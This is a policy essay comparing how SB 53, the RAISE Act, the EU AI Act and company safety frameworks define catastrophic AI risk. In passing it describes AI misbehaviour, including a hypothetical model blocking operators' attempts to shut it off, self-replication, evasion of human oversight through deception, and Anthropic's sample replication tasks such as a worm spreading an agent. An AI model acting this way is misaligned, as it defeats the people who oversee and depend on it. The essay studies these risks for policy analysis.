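# How Frontier AI Laws Define Catastrophic Risk: From Company Safety Policies to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

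## What a catastrophic-risk definition does in an AI law

California, New York and the European Union all have laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each law ties its main safety duties to a defined class of very large harm, called "catastrophic risk" in California and New York and "systemic risk" in the European Union. Companies have to look for dangers that fall within the definition and disclose some information about them to the public or a regulator. These laws largely leave it to companies to decide how to handle other dangers.

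Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which as amended uses California's definition almost word for word, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader regulation, has since August 2, 2025 required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU's postponement of its separate rules on high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers, as Lawfare's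 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

### Models, developers and frameworks

A foundation model is an AI model that has learned from a broad body of data and can perform many different tasks. Frontier models are the most advanced of these. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do, and they have chosen computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that progress has come mostly from training with more resources, so the models at the frontier are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25, a tenth of that. Computing power is a rough proxy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that gains in efficiency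 could produce more capable and riskier models below California's threshold.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concerning catastrophic risk apply only to large developers.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The central element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies began publishing these policies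 voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve of them by December 2025. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

### The five elements, and one accident

Suppose a city's water utility lets a frontier model control the chemical dosing at its treatment plant, and the model gets a dose wrong, seriously injuring sixty people. SB 53's definition applies to the risk of such an accident, since most of the statute's duties apply before anyone is hurt. Whether that risk counts as catastrophic depends on five elements, which appear in some form in most definitions of this kind.

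**The severity threshold** is the minimum amount of harm. SB 53 sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. On a natural reading, sixty injuries from ten unrelated faults in ten towns would not meet it. The threshold is somewhat imprecise because the statute does not define "serious injury". The figure of 50 was a drafting choice, and an earlier analysis of the same bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as 100 deaths. Researchers often use "catastrophic risk" to mean something far larger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example of catastrophic harm. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk contains no number.

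**The causal link** ties the harm to the model. SB 53's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" to the harm. A model that sets the wrong dose itself clearly contributes, while one that only formats the night's log for an engineer who sets the dose does not. The case is less clear if the model recommends the wrong dose and a tired engineer approves it, but this probably still meets the test, because a material contribution need not be the sole or main cause.

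**The list of ways the harm must come about** excludes the accident. SB 53 counts only harm from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A dosing error is none of these. The chemicals are not a weapon, nobody attacked a computer, and a human operator who made the same careless mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. Nor did the model evade control, since the utility could have switched it off at any moment.

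If the operators instead noticed the error and tried to cut the model off, and the model blocked their commands, the danger would fall within the definition because the model would be evading a user's control. The definition would also cover the danger from a poisoner who used expert-level help from the model to make a chemical weapon and emptied it into the reservoir. The number of victims and their injuries could be the same in all three cases.

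Short accounts of SB 53 often omit this element. The opening synopsis of the Assembly committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks simply as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the full list appears a page later. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* also defines the term by its numerical thresholds and gives weapons, attacks on infrastructure and autonomous action as examples of what it might include. A reader of either passage would reasonably conclude that the dosing error counts as a catastrophic risk.

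**The exclusions** remove risks that would otherwise qualify. If the poisoner could have found substantially the same instructions in a public source other than a foundation model, SB 53 excludes the risk from that information, however many people the poison might hurt. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a $2 billion drop in a company's market value would not count toward the threshold.

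**The duties that depend on the definition** give the other four elements their effect. In the version where the model locks out the operators, a developer with revenue of $600 million must have a framework that covers this kind of risk. A developer with revenue of $400 million needs no framework but would still have to report the incident to the state. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, regardless of what happens at the plant.

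The elements also do not apply equally to every duty. If the lockout had injured one person instead of sixty, it would fall far short of a catastrophic risk, but the developer would still have to report it because SB 53 separately counts loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a "critical safety incident".

A *legal hook* is a duty, power or remedy in law that attaches to a given harm. The simple dosing error has no hook in SB 53, but it may still be unlawful. The statute expressly preserves duties and remedies under other law, and the injured could sue the utility, and perhaps the developer, for negligence. But a lawsuit comes after the injury. A duty on the developer to look for the fault beforehand would be a separate hook, and a harm can easily have one without the other.

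### Why the wording matters when the law only requires disclosure

SB 53 sets no safety standard. As the Assembly committee describes it, developers only have to explain what they do about catastrophic risks, if they do anything. The definition of catastrophic risk might therefore seem to matter little, even to a company that explains its approach badly.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 determines what a company has to test for, publish and report, because nearly every operative clause uses the term. The law defines a framework as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the framework's capability thresholds cover capabilities that could pose such a risk. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services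 summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

The definition also determines which false statements SB 53 prohibits. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. In the water plant example with the plain dosing error, suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model often miscalculates doses, but the developer told the utility that it was safe for plant control. That statement would not breach this rule, because it does not concern a catastrophic risk, though it might well breach fraud or consumer protection law. SB 53's new whistleblower protections would not cover an employee who wanted to raise the alarm either, because they apply to staff responsible for safety incidents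 who report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" or a violation of the act. The employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can therefore sue over a promise the company wrote for itself, which gives a fairly modest disclosure law more force than it first appears to have. The penalty also makes the boundary of the framework, and therefore of the definition, worth arguing about.

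The definition matters even more in Europe. Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so they must act as well as disclose. The definition also helps determine which models these duties apply to, whereas SB 53 uses computing power and revenue for that purpose. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a model must both match the most advanced models in capability and exhibit systemic risk as the Act defines it. A very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might then be exempt from these duties.

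### Closed lists, open lists and residual clauses

SB 53 covers only incidents that involve a model "doing any of the following", which introduces a closed list. A harm that does not fit any item on the list is not covered, whatever its size, as in the example of the sixty people at the water plant.

An open list names some harms and leaves room for others. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, combines a fixed list with an open one. Companies that sign it must always assess four specified risks. They must also follow a process for identifying others, starting from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and a long list of examples, including major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. Companies would therefore at least consider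 the dosing error, but it might not count as a systemic risk. *Article 3* of the AI Act says such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". An error at one plant would hardly qualify, though the same fault in a model that controls several hundred plants would be more likely to.

A residual clause falls between these. It is a final item added to an otherwise closed list to cover other harms of comparable severity. SB 1047, California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53, had one. If SB 53 had one too, the injured townspeople could reasonably argue that a mass poisoning is comparable to the listed harms. They could still lose, because courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it.

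One argument for closed lists is that a developer can tell in advance what it must test for, and a prosecutor can show that it failed to do so. With an open list, much depends on the company's judgment of what else belongs there, and a company has reasons to judge narrowly. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, similarly notes that the EU Code requires developers to set their limits in advance but lets them choose how much risk is acceptable.

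A closed list has to be amended when the dangers change. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review provides a routine way to keep track of the leading developers, but it does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the law has no similar routine for tracking what their models might do.

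It therefore matters where the listed harms came from. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and they describe company frameworks as an established industry practice. The frameworks address many of the same risks. In METR's table of the twelve policies, eleven address chemical or biological weapons in some form, while only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, list manipulation. Did legislators adopt the companies' lists, or did both draw on something older? And which harms do the legal definitions leave out?

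## The risk lists of 2023 and 2024: company policies and government texts

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, but much of its list of dangers had already appeared in writing. Two months earlier, several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised the White House that they would test new models for the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, to hack and to copy themselves. Company policies and government texts appeared in turn over the following ten months, and several of them cite one another. METR first compared the company policies in August 2024, when it examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three policies overlap heavily on weapons and hacking and much less on everything else.

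### Anthropic, September 2023

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19. The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defined as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model causes directly and that would not have occurred without it. Anthropic's examples of this scale were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 is broader because it sets far lower figures for deaths and damage and requires only that the model contribute materially to the harm. Anthropic considered "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" important but outside the policy's scope.

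Anthropic saw at least two sources of catastrophe. One was misuse, such as for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Another was autonomy and replication, in which a model might spread by itself and act against the intentions of its designers or users, even if nobody meant any harm.

Anthropic assigned models to levels to decide when they needed stronger safeguards, loosely following the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. A model reaches level 3 if it can substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself. A model also counts as level 3 if it could do either after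 further training that costs less than 1 percent as much as the original run. Anthropic would test for these abilities during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more computation), and would pause if the model reached level 3 before the required safeguards were in place.

Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline, reasoning that one dangerous model on the market does not justify releasing another. SB 53 similarly excludes publicly available information only if it can be found in a source other than a foundation model.

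Anthropic's level 3 tests were much more developed for replication than for misuse. It listed five sample tasks for replication, each of which should take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model sets up a working imitation of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and collects the access keys of customers who mistype. In another, it writes a worm that spreads a language-model agent across badly secured machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it meets the threshold if it passes half the tasks. Anthropic had published no test for weapons or cyberattacks. It planned to work out with outside experts who might attempt an attack, which abilities would help them and how to measure those abilities, and it reported disagreement about each of these steps.

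According to the policy, the list is short because Anthropic concentrated on the sources of catastrophe it thought "most likely to arise first" and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. Other work at the company covered misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy. Automated AI research appears only in some speculative notes about level 4.

Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR. It also cited emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

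### OpenAI, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had settled on these before it finished the document. Its November statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit named cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication, and OpenAI's Aleksander Madry listed the same four areas for the US Senate while the company was still drafting the framework.

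OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals", or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It used the same dollar figure as Anthropic but did not specify a number of deaths. The definition also covers harm that a model causes indirectly, including through other people's decisions, which is how persuasion would cause most of its harm.

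Each category has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below. The high and critical levels show what worried the company.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | An expert can develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training can make one | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can make a known one, or the model can complete the whole process itself |
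| Cybersecurity | The model finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | The model finds working exploits of every severity in all software, or plans and executes new kinds of attack given only a goal |
| Persuasion | The model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | The model can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
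| Model autonomy | The model does open-ended research work that is a significant step toward improving itself | The model survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes the company's systems, or does AI research entirely by itself |

OpenAI tracked persuasion because strong persuasion takes people a lot of effort, which keeps it rare, whereas a model could make any content within its ability almost free to produce. OpenAI thought this could dramatically affect elections at the high level and would be a weapon for controlling nation-states at the critical level. These thresholds are much harder to apply than the others. Testers can check whether an exploit works, but OpenAI did not explain how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. The cutoff for release was also high, since OpenAI could still release a model at the medium level, which it expected to significantly aid biased journalism,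 get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams.

OpenAI chose these four categories for a more ambitious reason than Anthropic's. It had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, since each would have to cross at least one. If that is right, the list can be short without missing much, because even an unforeseen disaster would need one of the four abilities. Separate categories were also practical because abilities in different fields improve at different speeds, and OpenAI could assign specialists to each category and add safeguards only where necessary.

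The tripwire argument is plausible for attacks and for models that escape control, since both require some unusual ability, but it does not work for accidents. The model that gets the chemical dose wrong at the water plant could score low in all four categories, and it would probably become safer as it became more capable. OpenAI did acknowledge that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns".

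### Google DeepMind, May 2024

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on May 17, 2024, with four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. It uses the phrase "severe risks" but does not define catastrophe or give a figure for deaths or damage. For each domain, DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It called these thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

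In biosecurity, a model reaches a threshold if it significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat or an expert develop a new one. In cybersecurity, it reaches a threshold if it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, or if it lets an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure. A model reaches the autonomy threshold if it can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

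Machine learning research differs from the other risk areas because faster research does not hurt anyone by itself, but DeepMind was worried about what would follow. Its lower threshold was a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. Such a speedup might help malicious actors obtain cutting-edge systems. The higher threshold was a model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor. Anyone with enough computing power could then quickly reach abilities beyond every other threshold in the framework. OpenAI had listed the same danger under model autonomy.

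DeepMind's policy hardly covers loss of control. DeepMind defined both autonomy and machine learning research as misuse risks, so the concern was what people might do with a model that has these capabilities. It listed protection against systems that act against humans only as a possible addition to later versions, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which it already tested for. SB 53's clause on models that evade the control of their developer or user therefore closely resembles part of Anthropic's first policy but has no close equivalent in DeepMind's.

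DeepMind explained its choices the most briefly of the three, saying that preliminary research suggested future models were most likely to pose risks in these domains. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the framework's aim as dealing with risks beyond those of present-day models. DeepMind meant the framework to complement Google's other policies on responsible AI and planned to have it fully in place in early 2025.

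### What governments wrote in the same months

The earliest of the government texts, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), dates from July 21, 2023, before any of the three policies. It is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, and it applies to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies promised to have testers attack such models in search of flaws, a practice called red-teaming, and to pay significant attention to five areas:

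- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to making weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting models to other systems and tools, including the capacity to control physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

A separate commitment covered research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The list set no minimum amount of harm and omitted nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy two months later kept weapons, hacking and self-copying, and added numerical thresholds for harm. It did not give societal risks or the control of physical systems their own categories. The earlier list's item on physical systems comes closest to the dosing error at the water plant.

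President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was closer in form to a legal definition. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It gave three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

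These are essentially the dangers that SB 53 later listed, but the order introduces them with "such as", so other dangers can also count. The order sets no severity threshold beyond the word "serious". A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous uses. Paul Scharre explained why in comments that CNAS (2023), a Washington research center, published three days after the order, saying that the training needed to remove a model's safeguards often costs only a few hundred dollars.

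The order's opening sections also name fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, worker displacement and threats to privacy, but the administration did not use these risks to decide which models counted as dual-use. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

The G7 countries published the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on the same day as Biden's order. It reuses much of the White House list, in places word for word. Both texts note that offensive cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 added nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure and models that train other models. It also listed bias, privacy and disinformation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, without suggesting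 that they were lesser risks. The last item is the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", a phrase that reappears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act.

Several lists of risks existed by the Seoul summit in May 2024, but the companies that signed the summit's main document adopted none of them. That document, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came out on May 21, four days after DeepMind's framework. In it, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds at which such risks became intolerable and explain how it had chosen them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The document does not list any severe risks,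 and it mentions societal risks only as a subject for research.

Governments were more specific the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that can evade human oversight, for example through manipulation, deception or autonomous replication. Their examples did not include cyberattacks.

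| Date | Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or loss of control | Bias, disinformation or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | White House commitments | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | Bias and privacy |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic policy | CBRN | Yes | Autonomy and replication | Left to other work |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, definition | CBRN | Yes | Evasion of human control | All three, but outside the definition |
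| October 30, 2023 | G7 code | CBRN | Yes | Self-replication | All three |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI framework | CBRN | Yes | Model autonomy | Bias left to other work; persuasion tracked |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind framework | Biological | Yes | Autonomy, as a form of misuse | No |
| May 21, 2024 | Seoul company commitments | None listed | None listed | None listed | Research on "societal risks" |
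| May 22, 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement, main examples | Chemical, biological | No | Evasion of human oversight | No |

Weapons, hacking and self-replication had appeared together before the companies published their frameworks. The dates do not show who influenced whom, since Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves agreed to the White House text.

### What companies did with a free choice

The Seoul commitments left the risk categories open, so the frameworks that followed are a rough test of whether companies would choose the original list themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments. METR identified nine elements that many of the twelve policies published by December 2025 share. All twelve include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine of the policies have capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

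The policies cover fairly similar dangers. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common, although its table shows only six of the twelve policies covering automated AI research. Autonomous replication, persuasion and models that deceive their developers are less common. METR is not quite a neutral observer, since it proposed the format and advised Anthropic on the first policy, but anyone can check its counts against the published documents.

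Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, is the clearest exception. In the UK government's Seoul announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named the most pressing concerns as misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA also lists unlawful discrimination at scale, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere and NVIDIA show that a company could include ordinary harms in a frontier safety framework, but most companies chose not to.

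### Why these dangers suited company policies

To decide before release whether a model is too dangerous, a company needs something it can measure, such as the model's abilities. Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds. For weapons, Anthropic suggested measuring how much a model helps through controlled experiments in which people with similar expertise attempt a task with and without it. The damage from disinformation is harder to predict with such tests because it depends on who spreads the disinformation and who believes it.

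Testing cannot be the whole explanation, because developers can test for bias before release too, and the White House commitments expected them to. Self-replication and similar risks were also hard to assess, as were biological weapons in 2023. Bias lacks the right kind of severity. It can do great damage in total, but the damage is spread over many separate decisions about jobs, loans or medical care, so it is difficult to point to one event with thousands of deaths, or to one threshold at which a company should stop training.

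The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, gave the fullest statement of the industry's reasoning in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It listed four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds to the danger compared with existing tools such as search engines, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to reverse. The Forum put the scale at severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, well below the hundreds of billions in the Anthropic and OpenAI texts. For comparison, it cited the UK's national risk register, which counts an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds in damage.

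These criteria fit biological weapons very well, cyberattacks reasonably well and autonomous behavior less well. The Forum described autonomous behavior as an entirely novel danger without established methods of assessment, so the case for including it depends mostly on how bad and irreversible the outcome would be. The document dates from June 2025, almost two years after the first policy, so it is better evidence of how companies defend the list than of how they chose the risks on it.

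The Forum also said that jurisdictions generally recognize the dangers in these frameworks, and that some are already subject to international law, while cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. This agreement is probably a large part of the appeal of focusing on these dangers. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, so a company can refuse to help make nerve gas without taking a political side. A company that restricts persuasion, however, has to decide which uses are legitimate. OpenAI's own examples of what a moderately persuasive model could assist included both get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company later moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through other policies.

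People who agree that an outcome would be terrible may still disagree about how likely it is. In 2023, for example, people disagreed strongly about whether a language model could do much to bring about a man-made pandemic. Companies responded by making their promises conditional. A developer could commit to stronger safeguards if a model ever reached a threshold, without first having to settle how soon that would happen.

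### The early criticism

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, reviewed the Anthropic and OpenAI policies in *Scaling AI Safely*, before DeepMind had published its own. The Federation considered them a clear improvement on having no policies and thought other developers should follow their example. But it found them underspecified, not cautious enough and weak on what it called structural risks.

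Some of the Federation's objections concerned the wording within each category. Anthropic's level 3 depends on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and reasonable people could disagree about what is substantial. Since safeguards cost money, a company has an incentive to decide that an increase is not substantial. Neither company had said how much risk it was prepared to accept. The Federation wanted numbers where possible. It accepted that the science was too young to supply many of them, and that premature numbers could turn testing into a box-checking exercise.

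The Federation also noticed that the two lists did not match. OpenAI tracked persuasion, which Anthropic did not mention. Both lists covered autonomy, but OpenAI included people's misuse of autonomous models, while Anthropic concentrated on what the model itself might do. The Federation thought that a good framework should cover adverse effects on users as well as weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and unknown future risks.

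It accepted the focus on catastrophe, arguing that these policies control how companies build and release their most advanced models and that catastrophic risks are the most serious consequence of doing so. It said developers should use other policies for disinformation, harmful outputs and synthetic sexual content. Developers defended their policies in a similar way. OpenAI pointed to its separate work on bias, hallucination and misuse, and Google DeepMind pointed to Google's existing responsibility practices. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it repeated that the listed categories were not the only risks it monitored.

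The defense is partly reasonable. A company can have several policies, and a framework that can require a halt to training probably works better if it is reserved for a few extreme cases. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to revise their lists, so a missing category might be added later. But readers had to trust that the other policies were adequate, and the frameworks contained no comparable thresholds or promises to halt development for the harms those policies covered.

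Structural risks are harder to address, because no single company's list can deal with them. The Federation compared them to climate change, where no one company's emissions raise the sea level. Harm from AI may similarly come from many systems interacting across society, none of which would look catastrophic in its developer's tests, so pausing one model would do little to prevent it. The Federation also worried that impressive company safety policies would make regulation seem less urgent. It wanted governments to address what the voluntary policies left out, and it considered public rules especially necessary for structural risks, which those policies handled worst.

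## California's SB 1047 and the first statutory draft

On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which put the familiar list of dangers into statutory language. An earlier Wiener bill, SB 294, would have required AI laboratories to practice "responsible scaling", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Anthropic used the same phrase in the title of its policy. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The list of harms was the same in mid-April as in February, but legislators rewrote much of it over the summer.

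### The four items

Wiener's original text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), and the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) both use the term "hazardous capability". A model has such a capability if someone could use it to enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
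- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would violate the Penal Code, California's main criminal statute, if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

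SB 1047's severity threshold of $500 million was far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Anthropic and OpenAI policies. A cyberattack causing that much damage would be far from existential, although ITIF, a think tank that opposed the bill, described the bill's targets as "existential threats" in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024).

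The threshold was also uneven, because the weapons item counted only casualties while the next two counted only monetary damage. A cyberattack that cut power to several hospitals and killed two hundred patients, but did $40 million of damage, would not have met any of the first three items. A radiological bomb that hurt nobody but left a business district unusable would not have met them either. Both could have qualified only under the residual clause at the end.

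The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the bill but objected to these thresholds. It asked legislators to remove the $500 million figure and to count property damage from weapons, according to comments reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It argued that developers would find the figure extremely hard to assess in early testing. This objection is sound, because a test can show that a model breaks into a practice network but not whether a real attack would cost $400 million or $600 million. Without any figure, though, the bill would have treated a brief outage at one small utility as a critical harm. Legislators kept the $500 million threshold and later added mass casualties as an alternative for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. This change covered the hospital case but not the bomb.

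### Borrowing the criminal law

SB 1047's third item relies on criminal law, so a court would not have to decide whether a model is "autonomous," a technical question with no agreed answer. Executive Order 14110 had referred to models evading human control, which leaves a court to decide what control means. Under SB 1047, the court would decide whether a person who did what the model did would have broken the Penal Code. For example, if a model that manages one company's accounts starts emptying the accounts of others, the court could find that a person who did this would have committed theft, without settling whether the model has agency. Courts already know how to recognize theft, and developers can look up the offenses in advance.

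The drawback is that this covers autonomy only when it leads to crime. A model that reached Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold by copying itself onto rented hardware might commit no offense, however far it spread, if it paid for the hardware with lawfully obtained money.

A harder problem is that most crimes require a state of mind as well as an act, so someone who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake is not a thief. The April text did not explain how to apply this requirement to a model, and legislators tried several solutions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, describes two. The June 5 version of the bill covered conduct that would be a crime if a human did it "with the necessary mental state", and required bodily harm, theft or damage to property. The committee then proposed limiting the provision to conduct that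 would be a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it with the required mental state. California law uses those terms for fixed lists of offenses, mostly violent ones, so a huge electronic theft might not have counted.

Assuming the mental state could also have the odd effect of covering accidents, because almost any destructive accident would be a crime if somebody caused it on purpose. If the dosing error at the water plant had caused mass casualties, a prosecutor could have argued that it met the June wording, because a human who deliberately released the same dose would be guilty of poisoning people.

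The final text replaced "autonomously" with a requirement that the model act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. Limited oversight is easier to prove than autonomy because it depends on what the people around the model were doing. The conduct also had to cause death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and to be a crime that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Helping or soliciting such a crime also counted.

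It was unclear how a court would find recklessness in a model, and the veto meant that no court had to decide. The most sensible reading is probably that a court would ask whether a person who behaved as the model did would have been at least grossly negligent. That reading would exclude an ordinary dosing error but might cover a model that kept raising the dose despite an hour of alarms.

### Harder without the model

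The April definition counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were, roughly, those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as models that were. The test therefore compared a world with covered models to one without any. As under Anthropic's policy, a developer could not defend its model by arguing that a rival's model was equally dangerous.

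Comparing the harm a model causes with what people could do without it works well when the model only provides information. If a chemistry textbook explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the explanation adds little danger. The comparison works badly when the model acts by itself. The Assembly committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The bill might not cover cyberattacks by a model either, since a skilled team of human hackers might be able to do the same.

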